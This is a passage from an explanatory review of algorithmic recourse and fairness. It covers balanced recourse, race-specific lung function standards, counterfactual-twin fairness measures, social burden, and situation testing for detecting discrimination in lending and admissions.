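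Gao and Lakkaraju also used three measures adapted from research on residential segregation. They applied four existing recourse methods to two credit datasets, comparing men with women in one and age groups in the other. Every method worsened at least two of its six scores, but only 12 of the 24 scores worsened overall. In the data grouped by age, the changes were tiny. In the German Credit data, the CCHVAE method raised the Atkinson index, which measures how unevenly a group is spread, from 0.179 to 0.234. The same method reduced segregation on another measure.

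The study suggests that recourse can increase segregation when everyone follows it, but does not show that matching within groups is the cause. CCHVAE resembles the within-group rule more than some of the other methods do, because it learns what is realistic for people with the applicant's immutable features. The method by Wachter and colleagues has no such condition, yet it made four of its six scores worse, compared with three for CCHVAE.

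The proposed remedy, *balanced recourse*, is nearly the opposite of the within-group rule. It looks for approved profiles that are common in both groups. One version draws profiles with a probability proportional to:

P(x | man, approved) · P(x | woman, approved)

A profile with a density of 0.5 among approved men and 0.02 among approved women scores 0.01, while one with a density of 0.2 in both groups scores 0.04. The method then picks the closest sampled profile that the decision rule accepts, leaving the applicant's sex unchanged. It therefore satisfies the fixed-attribute rule but breaks the within-group rule.

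Balanced recourse reduced the index in the simple example to 2.35 and did not worsen any score on the two credit datasets. On the German data, however, its two versions required 2.4 and 2.9 times as much effort as the method by Wachter and colleagues, and one of them often failed to find valid advice. It is difficult to justify requiring extra work from refused applicants for a benefit that goes mostly to society, especially since Gao and Lakkaraju acknowledge that segregation is not always unfair. Groups may differ because their members chose to invest in different qualifications.

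Later work extended the study of recourse at scale to competition and changing standards. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) argues that one person's recourse can harm others. In one of its hypothetical examples, a university stops offering recourse because of its effects, and future applicants lose the benefit. *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models* (2025) found that the standard tends to rise when places are limited and the model learns from improved applicants. Jabbari notes that lower costs and more successful advice overall may not benefit every group equally, and leaves designing fair policies under competition to future work. These studies concern how many people follow advice, so they do not settle whose records the advice should come from.

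### Lung function and race

In medicine, lung function tests have compared people with their own group, though to detect illness rather than to offer recourse by telling patients what to change. The tests compare a patient's result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Many laboratories also took race into account. They lowered the expected lung volumes by 10–15% for patients of African or Asian ancestry (Hughes, 2024, *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*).

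In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published separate reference equations for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. The case for separating them was based on measured differences. According to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, Black people had 12–15% lower lung function than White people of the same age, sex and height. If this difference were harmless, a single standard would wrongly label some healthy Black people as ill.

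But if the difference partly reflects harm, a separate standard makes that harm look normal. Suppose a Black patient breathes out 3 litres and the expected value is 4 litres, so the result is 75% of the expected value. If the laboratory lowers the expected value by 12%, to 3.52 litres, the same result becomes 85%. If results below 80% count as abnormal, the adjustment turns an abnormal result into a normal one.

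*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* argues that using race in this way may mask the effects of systemic racism. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* calls race a poor proxy for the causes of lower lung function, and considers childhood exposure to pollution and poor nutrition more plausible explanations than innate differences. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, recommended replacing race-specific equations with GLI Global, a weighted average of the earlier equations. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that *race-neutral* is a loose name for GLI Global because the average still comes from race-specific equations, although a patient's race no longer determines which equation applies.

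*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that, after the change, normal results at a hospital laboratory became less common among Black patients and more common among White and Hispanic patients. Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reported national estimates that the new equations would raise annual disability payments to Black veterans by $1.1 billion, cut payments to White veterans by $524 million, and disqualify another 754,000 Black people from firefighting jobs.

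Reclassification alone does not show which standard is more accurate. Follow-up data in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* support the change to race-neutral equations. Black patients whose results went from normal to abnormal later followed a similar course to Black patients with abnormal results under both equations. White patients whose results went from abnormal to normal resembled those with normal results under both. But the data come from a single centre, and in larger datasets the old and new equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well.

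The old standard may also have made some patients' disability ratings or compensation too low. Mass General Brigham, in *Efforts Underway to End Race Based Lung Function Assessments*, describes a 2025 article calling for a remedy for these patients. The hospital group has adopted the new equation.

Measurements from one racial group, like loan records, can mix natural variation with the effects of past disadvantage. Standards based on them can therefore be too low or too high. The separate lung standards set a lower expected value for Black patients, which could hide illness. A within-group search can set a higher target for women than they need if the bank used to demand more from them.

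### No field evidence yet

No published field study appears to have compared people who received advice based on their own group's records with people who received advice based on everyone's. The recourse experiments described above used simulations or existing records.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) explains that real recourse data could include the same person's outcomes before and after acting on advice. Even then, researchers could not attribute the whole difference to the advice, because unrecorded circumstances might change in between. Such data are scarce. In *Towards socially acceptable algorithmic models*, Yetukuri (2024) needed a record of which actions people had accepted after being refused, for a different method, and had to generate the actions artificially.

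*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes the closest field evidence, two trials of job recommendations in France. Researchers randomly assigned 18,947 job seekers in 2022 and 30,973 in 2023 to different recommendation algorithms, and recorded their clicks, applications and hires. The trials tested recommendations of vacancies, not advice on how to overturn a refusal, so they cannot show whether own-group advice works better.

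They do show that a large randomised comparison of recommendations is feasible. A lender could randomly give refused applicants advice based on either their own group's records or everyone's, after checking that its decision rule would accept applicants who followed either kind. It would then need to record who completed the changes, what the changes cost and who got the loan. The comparison would have to include people who gave up, because otherwise advice that only a few can follow might look successful.

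## Fair effort and fair advice across groups

Advice can be easy to follow but still unfair, for example if it asks women to save more than men with the same finances. Researchers have proposed several standards of fairness, some based on comparing individuals and others on comparing group averages. Neither the fixed-attribute rule nor the within-group rule is enough to meet any of them.

### Similar people, similar advice

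*Individual fairness* requires that similar people get similar treatment. For recourse costs, one way to write this is:

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · dissim(x, y)

Here r is a person's recourse cost, dissim is the dissimilarity between two people, and L is a constant that limits how fast the cost may rise with dissimilarity. Two people with zero dissimilarity must have equal costs, so the standard depends on which differences dissim counts.

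A protected attribute presumably should not count toward how similar two people are. *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) defines a protected feature as one for which the distance between any two values is zero. A woman and a man who match in every other respect then have a dissimilarity of zero. The within-group rule, however, works like an infinite penalty for a difference in sex, which puts the same two people infinitely far apart.

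One reply is that the two distances measure different things. Ehyaei and colleagues distinguish how dissimilar two people are from the effort needed to change, using eye colour in a drug trial as an example. Nobody can change their eye colour, so the effort is infinite, but two patients with different eye colours may be almost identical for clinical purposes. Similarly, sex can be irrelevant to how a bank should treat an applicant and still be something she cannot change.

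This reply works for the fixed-attribute rule, which in effect treats a change of sex as infinitely difficult. It works less well for the within-group rule, because a woman can copy a man's savings without becoming a man. That rule needs a different kind of distance, based on how much we can learn from one person's record about what would work for someone else. Setting this distance to infinity between men and women assumes that men's records provide no information about women's options, which is rarely true.

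In the four-case example, suppose a man applies with the same income of 30 and savings of 4 as the refused woman, and the bank requires a total of 38 from everyone. If the system copies whole cases within each group, his recourse cost is 5 and hers is 14. Their dissimilarity is zero, so the within-group rule violates individual fairness. Under the fixed-attribute rule, both can copy the first man's figures, so each has a recourse cost of 5.

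If the bank instead requires 46 from women, the fixed-attribute rule also fails. A system that tests each case's figures with the applicant's own sex would assign her an effort of 14 and him 5. Fixing the attribute gives equal treatment here only if the decision rule ignores sex.

### Equality at the higher cost

Ehyaei and colleagues propose a way to make advice fair even when the decision rule is not. They start with *robust* recourse, which is advice that must still work if the person's true features differ slightly from the recorded ones. Their method treats a change in a protected attribute as having zero size, so even the smallest allowance for error includes it. The advice must therefore also work for the person's *counterfactual twin*, the version of that person predicted by a causal model if their protected attribute had been different.

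As the allowance for error shrinks to zero, the cost of this advice becomes:

r_fair(v) = maxₐ r(vₐ)

Here vₐ is the version of person v with attribute value a, and the maximum is taken over all versions, including the person as they are. Each person is assigned the effort required of whichever version has the hardest path.

With thresholds of 46 for women and 38 for men, the woman needs a change of at least 12 to succeed, while the man with the same finances needs only 4. If sex affects nothing else, they are each other's twins, and the method recommends a change of 12 to both. She gains nothing, and he has to do 8 more than the bank requires. The bank could have made their required changes equal at 4 by lowering its threshold for women to 38.

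In simulations with ordinary recourse, the largest gap in effort between a person and their twin ranged from 0.55 to 3.4 times the average effort. The method always reduced this gap to zero, because it is defined to do so. The researchers also proved that, for linear models and under certain conditions, advice with no gap exists for people whose twins get the same decision. The proof does not cover a refused woman whose male twin would get the loan, although she has the strongest complaint.

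### Equal average cost

Other standards compare groups. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, define a person's recourse as the distance to the nearest profile that the decision rule accepts. They average this distance over the refused people in each group and train the rule to predict accurately while keeping the averages close:

|r(G₁⁻) − r(G₂⁻)| ≤ ε

G₁⁻ and G₂⁻ are the refused members of the two groups, and ε is the largest gap allowed.

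This standard is meant to stop a system from offering one group only token recourse, such as telling its refused applicants to double their net worth while telling those from another group to take a cheap course in managing money. Gupta and colleagues also answer the objection that equalising recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged people. The objection assumes that the bar was in the right place, when its position may itself be evidence of disadvantage.

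Their measure leaves out the sets of permitted actions that Ustun and colleagues use, so the nearest accepted profile might differ from the applicant in a feature she cannot change. Adding the fixed-attribute rule would prevent this, but it would not make the averages equal.

Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show why with a single feature, income, measured as the difference from the average. Incomes in both groups are normally distributed around the same average, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The bank approves everyone above zero, which is half of each group, and makes no mistakes in this example.

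For a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the average shortfall among people below zero is:

E[−X | X < 0] = σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

The average recourse cost is therefore about 0.80 in the narrower group and 1.60 in the wider one, even though the decision does not use group membership and no recommendation changes a person's group. If each group has many past cases, drawing its recommendations only from those cases would barely change the averages, because the nearest approved case in each group is just above zero.

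The bank applies one threshold to everyone's income, so it is debatable whether it has done anything wrong. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider the result unfair because people in one group have to work harder than similar people in the other. They also point out that the bank could equalise the effort perfectly only by approving everyone or no one, because the difference comes from the incomes.

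They therefore consider changing the incomes. In one simulation, everyone in the wider group who is more than 1.5 below the threshold gets a subsidy of 1.5. No decision changes, but by the formula above the group's average shortfall falls from 1.60 to about 0.92. But the cut-off creates a new unfairness, because someone who was 1.6 short is now 0.1 short, while someone who was 1.4 short gets no subsidy and is still 1.4 short.

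### The counterfactual-twin standard

Equal averages can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. In another example by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both groups, and the bank approves everyone with a 1. Refused people in both groups need the same average effort to get approved. But in the causal model, changing a person's group always reverses the feature, so every refused person would have been approved had they belonged to the other group.

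They therefore propose comparing each person with their twin:

Δ = max |r(v) − r(vₐ)|

The maximum covers every person v and every value a of the protected attribute. Recourse is fair to individuals if Δ is zero, which means nobody's cost would have been different in another group.

This standard is separate from the fairness of the decision. In the income example, a person 0.5 below the threshold in the narrower group has a twin 1.0 below it in the wider group. The bank refuses both, so the decision does not depend on the group, but the twin needs twice as large a change to be approved.

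Two conditions together guarantee that twins need equal effort. The decision rule must use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, even indirectly. Both twins must also have the same actions open to them, and each action must take the same effort for both. A law or custom that keeps women out of certain jobs would break the second condition, whatever the bank does.

The researchers tested the first condition on simulated data with three features, two of which depended on the protected attribute. The table gives the results for one type of classifier, a support vector machine, on one of six datasets.

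| What the classifier used | Accuracy | Largest cost gap between twins |
|---|---|---|
| All three features and the protected attribute | 86.5% | 1.63 |
| All three features only | 86.4% | 1.80 |
| All three features and the attribute, with training for equal average cost | 68.1% | 1.36 |
| Only the feature that the attribute does not affect | 65.5% | 0 |
| That feature and the background causes of the other two | 86.5% | 0 |

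Gupta and colleagues' method, which trains for equal average effort across groups, reduced the gap in average distance from 0.96 to 0.04 but left a large gap between twins. It also lowered accuracy by 18 points here, although Gupta and colleagues reported that accuracy held up in their own tests. On the three datasets with a nonlinear pattern, it lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The method in the last row appears to be both fair and accurate, but its accuracy figure is an upper limit because the simulation supplied the true values of the background causes. A *background cause* is the part of a feature that the causal model does not attribute to other recorded features, such as the part of a person's income that does not depend on their sex. A bank would have to infer these values from assumptions that it cannot test.

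This approach can also limit recourse. The experiment treated background causes as fixed, so people could change the decision through only one of the three features. Twins needed equal effort partly because everyone had lost the other two options.

### How proxies get past the constraint

In these simulations, removing the protected attribute from the classifier did not consistently improve the fairness of recourse, because proxies for it remained.

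Suppose a woman has an income of 30 and savings of 4, but would earn 34 if she were a man because her employer underpays women. The bank does not record sex and requires everyone's income and savings to total 38. She is 4 short, but as a man she would have exactly 38 and get the loan. Even if the advice leaves her sex unchanged and comes only from women's records, she will still need 4 more than she would as a man.

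A man who really has an income of 30 and savings of 4 would also need 4, so she is treated the same as him but not the same as her twin. Comparing her with this man takes her income as given, while the twin standard also counts the employer's discrimination. The twin standard therefore detects unfairness that arose outside the bank, though only as accurately as the causal model estimates what she would have earned.

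Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, in linear models where the protected attribute cannot change, twins need equal effort only if the attribute's total effect on the score, including its effects through other features, is zero. Fixing the attribute during the search does not remove those indirect effects.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in the Adult dataset. Their classifier did not use sex, age or nationality, and the search could not change these attributes or marital status. They sampled 10 people with an unfavourable prediction from each of the eight combinations of sex, age band and nationality, and estimated seven twins for each person. The average difference in required effort between a person and their twins was 24.32, and the largest was 61.53.

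The largest difference in effort was for a woman aged 38 or over from outside the United States, who worked 25 hours a week without pay. The easiest recommendation for her was to work 92 hours a week, with a measured effort of 67.0. If she had been a US national, it would have been to get a professional degree and work in the private sector, with an effort of 6.4. If she had also been male, the same recommendation would have had an effort of 5.5, so nationality mattered far more than sex in her case.

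The size of the gap depends heavily on the units. Her effort score of 67 is 92 hours minus 25, while education is measured in levels, so getting a professional degree counts as about the same effort as working six more hours a week. Another scale could shrink the gap or reverse it. The result does show that a person's protected attributes can alter the advice even when neither the classifier nor the search uses them, but whether such comparisons can serve as evidence of discrimination is a separate question.

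### Counting everyone the bank refuses

The measures of average effort include only refused people, so they don't reflect how many people in each group were refused. Suppose a bank refuses 600 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men, and each refused person needs 5 units of effort to reverse the decision. The averages are equal, but three times as many women have to make the effort.

Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the average cost by the refusal rate:

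C(s) = E[cost | group s, refused] × P(refused | group s)

In the example, this formula gives 3 for women and 1 for men. On one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulated datasets, a classifier trained for equal average cost seemed fair until they applied the formula. One group had a much higher refusal rate, and the corrected figures were far apart. The fixed-attribute and within-group rules cannot close such a gap, because they apply only after the bank has refused someone. The formula also requires a cost for every refused person, so it does not solve the problem in *FACEGroup* of an audit that excluded people who had no match.

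A further measure, *social burden*, covers only people who deserved approval:

B(s) = E[cost | group s, qualified, refused] × P(refused | group s, qualified)

A qualified applicant is one who would have repaid the loan. If the bank refuses 20% of qualified women and recourse takes those refused 10 units of effort on average, the social burden for qualified women is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The ideal is zero, since qualified applicants should not have to change anything.

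Barrainkua and colleagues object to judging fairness only by the gap between groups, because a system can close the gap by making the better-off group worse off. The method by Ehyaei and colleagues does this when it requires 12 from the man instead of 4. The alternative is to reduce the burden on whichever group has the highest burden.

Their training method, MISOB, pursues this goal without using protected attributes. It trains a classifier, calculates the recourse cost bᵢ of each qualified person whom the classifier refuses, and trains again with a new weight for every person:

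weightᵢ = 1 + α · N · bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ

N is the number of people, and α controls the strength of the correction. With 1,000 people and α = 0.3, someone who bears 1% of the total burden gets a weight of 4, and someone with no burden gets a weight of 1. The weights therefore push the next classifier more strongly toward approving the qualified people whom refusal would burden most.

The table shows the effect on social burden in the Adult dataset, with women and men as the groups.

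| Recourse method | Higher of the two burdens | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 4.73 → 2.59 | 0.54 → 0.33 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 1.29 → 0.79 | 0.04 → 0.21 |
| CCHVAE | 6.43 → 4.18 | 0.57 → 0.77 |

The researchers also grouped people by race, and by race and sex together, which made nine combinations of grouping and recourse method. In all nine, the highest group burden fell by between 27% and 45% with no loss of accuracy, but the gap between groups widened in six. For example, with the method by Wachter and colleagues, one sex's burden fell from 1.29 to 0.79 and the other's from 1.25 to 0.58. This result is worse by a standard of equal burdens, but it seems perverse to prefer the original classifier, under which both sexes had a higher burden.

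For comparison, they adjusted the original classifier to approve equal shares of the qualified people in each group. This raised the highest burden in eight of the nine combinations, so decisions that are fairer by this common standard can come with more burdensome recourse.

A lender would find social burden harder to measure, because it has no repayment records for the people it refused. It would have to estimate who was qualified, and past discrimination could bias that estimate.

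### When people can change different things

Most of these measures assume that everyone can change the same features. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* tested the effect of dropping that assumption, using a synthetic loan dataset with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. When everyone could change all four, a search given the full causal model found realistic advice that worked for 95.9% of refused people. The share fell to 53.9% when each person could change only two features, chosen at random, and to 22.0% when each could change only one.

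In the same paper, the researchers examined fairness between groups by giving each person a race at random, so that race had no effect on any feature or on the decision. Each person had one of two profiles and could change only two features. These were usually income and savings for the first profile, and the loan's amount and duration for the second. When 90% of white people but only 5% of non-white people had the first profile, a gap in recourse costs appeared between the races. Women already had higher recourse costs than men, and non-white women were the worst affected.

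In this simulation, no feature is a proxy for race, and the decision rule meets the first of the two conditions for equal costs between twins. The gap arises because people of different races can change different features, which violates the second condition. An audit that assumed everyone could change all four features would have missed the gap. The simulation shows that such gaps are possible but not how common they are, since the researchers invented the profiles.

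### One list of options for both groups

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) tried to meet individual and group standards together. Their system learns a list of up to five changes, and each refused person picks the smallest one that works. The individual standard requires similar shares of both groups to find a change that works. The group standard requires each group to have the same number of changes that work for at least 60% of its refused members. Both standards adapt measures from the FACTS audit.

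| Dataset | Groups | Found a working change, group standard only | Found a working change, both standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 97.5% and 98.5% | 99% and 100% |
| SSL (criminal justice) | Sex | 98% and 92% | 98% and 92% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 61.6% and 61.1% | 85% and 86% |

Adding the individual standard raised success rates on the Alzheimer's data because it rewards the system for helping more people. The group standard alone mainly rewards it for offering both groups the same number of choices. With both standards, the two groups had the same number of choices on every dataset.

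The individual standard used by Ezzeddine and colleagues measures access to recourse, not whether similar people get similar advice. But a shared list also helps somewhat with the latter. If the decision rule does not use sex, a woman and a man with otherwise identical features can make the same changes with the same effort. The list keeps protected attributes fixed but does not follow the within-group rule, because the system learns the list from both groups together.

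The success rates are less impressive because the system could recommend changes that people can't simply decide to make, and equal access to such changes is worth little. On the criminal justice data, it could change a person's age at their latest arrest. On the Alzheimer's data, it could change scores on tests of memory and daily functioning, which measure the illness.

### Advice that survives a new model

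Recourse also takes time, and the bank may replace its model before the applicant reapplies. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested *ElliCE* and two other methods whose advice is meant to hold under other, equally accurate models, in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. They assumed that everyone followed the advice and checked how much of it still worked after the model was updated.

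When advice was more reliable, the gaps between groups tended to be larger, both in average effort and in effort weighted by the refusal rate. The paper calls the second gap "social burden", although it covers everyone who was refused, not just qualified people. The profiles recommended by more reliable advice also tended to be less typical of successful people from the applicant's own group.

Equally accurate models agree most where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones in the data. These regions usually reflect the majority group, so reliable advice pushes everyone towards the majority's profile. Some methods kept pushing after their advice had reached its maximum reliability, which widened the gaps between groups for no benefit.

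Searching only within the applicant's own group would keep the advice closer to that group, but if the group is small, few of its approved cases might still be approved after the model changes.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that the institution should share the work of keeping advice valid. It could train several equally good replacement models and choose the one that honours the most past advice. If a person's advice has a probability p of working under a randomly chosen model, the probability that it works under at least one of k models is:

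1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3 and ten models, this is about 97%. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models made advice more reliable without widening the gaps between groups.

The formula applies to one person at a time, but the bank can use only one model for everyone. Most of the advice given to men might remain valid under one candidate model, and most of the advice given to women under another. Choosing the model that keeps the most advice valid overall would favour whichever group has more refused applicants. The bank could avoid that choice by honouring its old advice directly until an expiry date, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggested.

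## Comparing across groups to detect discrimination

A bank has to compare women with men to find out whether it treats women fairly, although the within-group rule forbids this comparison when the bank gives advice. Suppose again that the bank requires income and savings to total 46 from women and 38 from men, and that it refuses a woman with a total of 40. If it changed only the sex in her file, it would approve her. She cannot use this as advice, but it is strong evidence that sex affects the decision. A search that holds her sex fixed cannot find this evidence.

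Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish seeking recourse from contesting a decision in order to overturn it. Grounds for contesting often involve race, sex or age, which people cannot easily change, so Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual explanation cannot serve both purposes. In their example, an employer would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. A search for the smallest change might report only the extra year. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the explanation about race even if it counts as a larger change, because any measure of similarity is open to dispute.

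Protected attributes can also matter in combination. A model might reject a non-white woman when an auditor changes only her race or only her sex, but accept her when the auditor changes both. With n two-valued attributes, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, so three attributes require 7 tests and eight require 255. An auditor with access to the model can run them all, but a refusal letter cannot list them. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants test a limited number of changes they choose themselves.

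### Explicit and implicit bias

Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, distinguish two ways a model can disadvantage a group. One is *explicit bias*, in which the model uses the protected attribute directly. They test for this by changing only that attribute and checking whether the decision reverses. On the Adult dataset, this changed the prediction from low to high income for 13 women but only one man. On a law school dataset, 45 non-white people would have received a favourable prediction if they had been white, while only three white people would have benefited from the opposite change.

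A model has *implicit bias* if a seemingly neutral feature puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage. To look for it, Goethals and colleagues remove the protected attribute before training the model but keep a record of everyone's group. They then change one remaining feature at a time for each refused person. For feature j and group s, they calculate:

CoF(j, s) = (refused people in s whom a change in j alone would get approved) / (refused people in s)

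The PreCoF score is this share for the protected group minus the share for everyone else.

In a small example, a model predicts that students will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts failure for four girls and three boys. Changing schools would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the boys, so the score for school is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Hobby is more closely related to gender than school is, but its score is zero because the model does not use it.

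The two kinds of bias can work in opposite directions. A model trained on real student data that included gender had explicit bias against boys. Three boys would have received a better prediction as girls, and no girl would have benefited from the opposite change. When the researchers removed gender, the gap in favourable predictions grew from 4.3 to 11.5 percentage points in the boys' favour, although the girls had higher average grades. More of the girls attended the school with lower average grades, which lowered their predictions.

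Goethals and colleagues deliberately allow changes that are unrealistic or impossible. Suppose all the men in a hiring dataset are tall and all the women are short. A search restricted to realistic profiles could not show that a woman would have got the job if she had been taller, which an auditor would want to know. Goethals and colleagues also test every feature, so a company cannot hide bias by choosing a convenient distance measure.

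Changing one feature at a time overlooks people who are too far from approval for any single change to help. On the law school data, changing almost any feature reversed the prediction more often for white people than for non-white people. This happened because the white people with unfavourable predictions were closer to the threshold, not because the model treated them worse.

### Comparing the nearest women and men

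*Situation testing* looks for discrimination in records of past decisions. For a woman who complains of discrimination, the version that Thanh and colleagues published in 2011 works as follows:

1. Split the past cases into women and men.
2. Find the k women and the k men most similar to her, leaving sex out of the distance.
3. Compare the share of each group that the bank refused.

Unlike a search for advice, this needs refused cases as well as approved ones. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, write the difference as:

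Δp = p_c − p_t

Here p_c is the share of the nearest women whom the bank refused, and p_t is the share of the nearest men. The method flags a possible case of discrimination if Δp exceeds an agreed tolerance, which they set to zero. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, they calculate a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which runs upwards from:

Δp − 1.645 · √( [p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k )

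Suppose the bank refused 9 of the 15 nearest women and 3 of the 15 nearest men. The difference is 0.40 and the interval starts at 0.13, so the result is statistically significant. If the bank instead refused 6 of the men, the difference is 0.20 and the interval starts at −0.09, so chance could explain it. The formula is unreliable at the extremes because if the bank refused all 15 women and none of the men, the square root would be zero, implying complete certainty from only 30 people.

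### Searching around the counterfactual twin

If employers underpay women, situation testing misses this because it compares a woman with men who earn equally low salaries. In their counterfactual version, Alvarez and Ruggieri use the same group of women but select men who resemble the woman's counterfactual twin. They construct the twin by using a causal model to infer the background causes of her salary and bank balance, change her sex to male, and recalculate both figures.

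They tested this on invented records of 5,000 loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. The bank approved anyone whose score was high enough:

salary + 5 × balance > 225,000

This rule does not use sex, but the researchers generated the data so that being a woman lowered a person's salary by $15,000 on average. It also lowered her balance by an average of $1,200, plus 30% of the lost salary. On average, a woman's twin therefore scores 43,500 points more than she does: 15,000 + 5 × (1,200 + 4,500).

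One applicant has a salary of $35,000, and her counterfactual male twin has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The paper gives her own balance as $7,048 in one place and $7,948 in another. Standard situation testing compares her with men who have finances like hers, while the counterfactual version compares her with men who have finances like her twin's. The bank would refuse her with either balance, and it would also refuse her twin, whose score is only 120,056. The example therefore shows how the comparison group changes, but it doesn't show a woman being refused a loan she would have got as a man.

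With 15 neighbours in each group, standard testing flagged 55 women and the counterfactual version flagged 288, including all 55. The differences were statistically significant for 44 of the 55 and 272 of the 288. The table shows why the totals differ. Its scores are calculated by applying the bank's formula to the average salaries and balances that Alvarez and Ruggieri report, and its percentages are refusal rates.

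| Women flagged by | Nearest women | Men nearest to her | Men nearest to her twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods (55) | 224,837 (59%) | 227,919 (15%) | 257,276 (0%) |
| Only the counterfactual version (233) | 210,003 (92%) | 209,862 (99%) | 240,284 (5%) |

The bank refused nearly all the men whose finances were similar to those of the 233 women, so standard testing found no discrimination. It approved almost all the men whose finances were similar to those of the women's twins, and these men were well above the threshold.

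The 55 cases that standard testing found are harder to interpret. The bank's rule ignores sex, so a man and a woman with the same salary and balance always get the same decision. Standard testing would have flagged nobody if it had compared only exact matches. It flagged these women because their neighbours were not exact matches. On average, the nearest women scored just below the threshold and the nearest men just above it. Imperfect matching can therefore produce a statistically significant result.

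*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposes checking the twin directly, which an auditor can also do if they can query the bank's rule. This check flagged 376 women whom the bank refused but whose twins it would have approved. Some were missing from the 288, because a twin can be just above the threshold while most of the men near him are below it. The direct check gives a definite answer for one woman, provided her twin is accurate. Comparing her with her neighbours helps show whether her case is part of a wider pattern, which courts often want to know.

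### How far the result depends on the causal model

The loan experiment was a favourable test because Alvarez and Ruggieri built the disadvantage into the data and then gave their method the correct account of how it arose. The experiment shows that the method can trace a known disadvantage through to the bank's decisions. An auditor of a real bank has to assume a causal model, and the number of women flagged depends on that model. If sex has no effect on salary or balance in the model, each woman's twin has the same finances as she does, and the method becomes ordinary situation testing. If the model doubles the effect, more twins pass the threshold.

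Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that testing for bias where one already suspects it may sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They propose that the people affected and experts in the field first agree on a model. This would open the assumptions to scrutiny, though they could still be wrong. An auditor could also report the results under several plausible models, so that readers can see which cases depend on a disputed assumption.

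They also applied the method to the records of 21,790 law school applicants. The grades and test scores were real, but the researchers invented the admission rule, which weighted college grades at 0.6 and the entrance exam at 0.4. The results therefore don't show how any law school treated these applicants. With 15 neighbours in each group, the two methods flagged the following numbers of applicants.

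| Group tested | Standard testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white applicants | 33 | 256 |
| Women | 77 | 78 |
| Non-white women, treated as one group | 14 | 130 |

The causal model explains why the results for race and sex are so different. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) estimates from the same data that being non-white lowered the grade average by 0.22 points and the exam score by 4.64, while being a woman raised the grade average by 0.13 and lowered the exam score by 0.61. Under the admission rule, a non-white applicant's white twin therefore scores about 2 points more, but a woman's male twin scores only about 0.17 more. The counterfactual version can also find fewer cases than standard testing. With 25 neighbours, it flagged 106 women, while standard testing flagged 117.

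For non-white women, the researchers also tested race and sex separately and counted only those whom both tests flagged. This gave 8 cases, compared with 130 from the combined test. They see this as support for legal scholars who want the law to recognise *intersectional discrimination*, which affects people because of a combination of attributes. However, race accounts for most of the difference. Among the women whom only the combined test flagged, the separate test for race found average refusal rates of 93% for similar non-white applicants and 23% for the white comparison group. The corresponding rates in the test for sex were 96% and 94%. Requiring two separate findings can therefore miss people whose disadvantage comes mainly from one attribute, but the result is weaker evidence that the combination causes a distinct harm.

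### Can the same person have another race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the idea behind these comparisons because she sees race as a social category that shapes people's schooling, work and opportunities, and how others interpret their other characteristics. She therefore thinks it makes little sense to imagine a Black applicant becoming white while everything else about them stays the same. *Mutatis Mutandis* quotes her as writing that treating discrimination as the effect of race "misrepresents what race is and how it produces effects in the world".

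Álvarez and Ruggieri accept part of this criticism. In their example, a university denies tenure to Clara, a researcher, because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and did not get tenure, so comparing her with him suggests the university treated her fairly. But Clara is a mother, and motherhood tends to reduce women's research output more than fatherhood reduces men's. If she would have published 18 papers as a man, the better comparison may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure. They argue that a causal model can make this adjustment, and that Kohler-Hausmann rejects such models without offering an alternative. They still consider the comparison with Mike useful for detecting direct discrimination, or when no better comparison is available.

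This reply addresses the complaint that everything else stays the same, but not the deeper objection. To construct Vincent, someone has to decide which parts of Clara's life would have been different and which make her the same person, and this cannot be settled from the data. The figure of 18 papers is an estimate of a disadvantage, not a fact about what Clara would have done.

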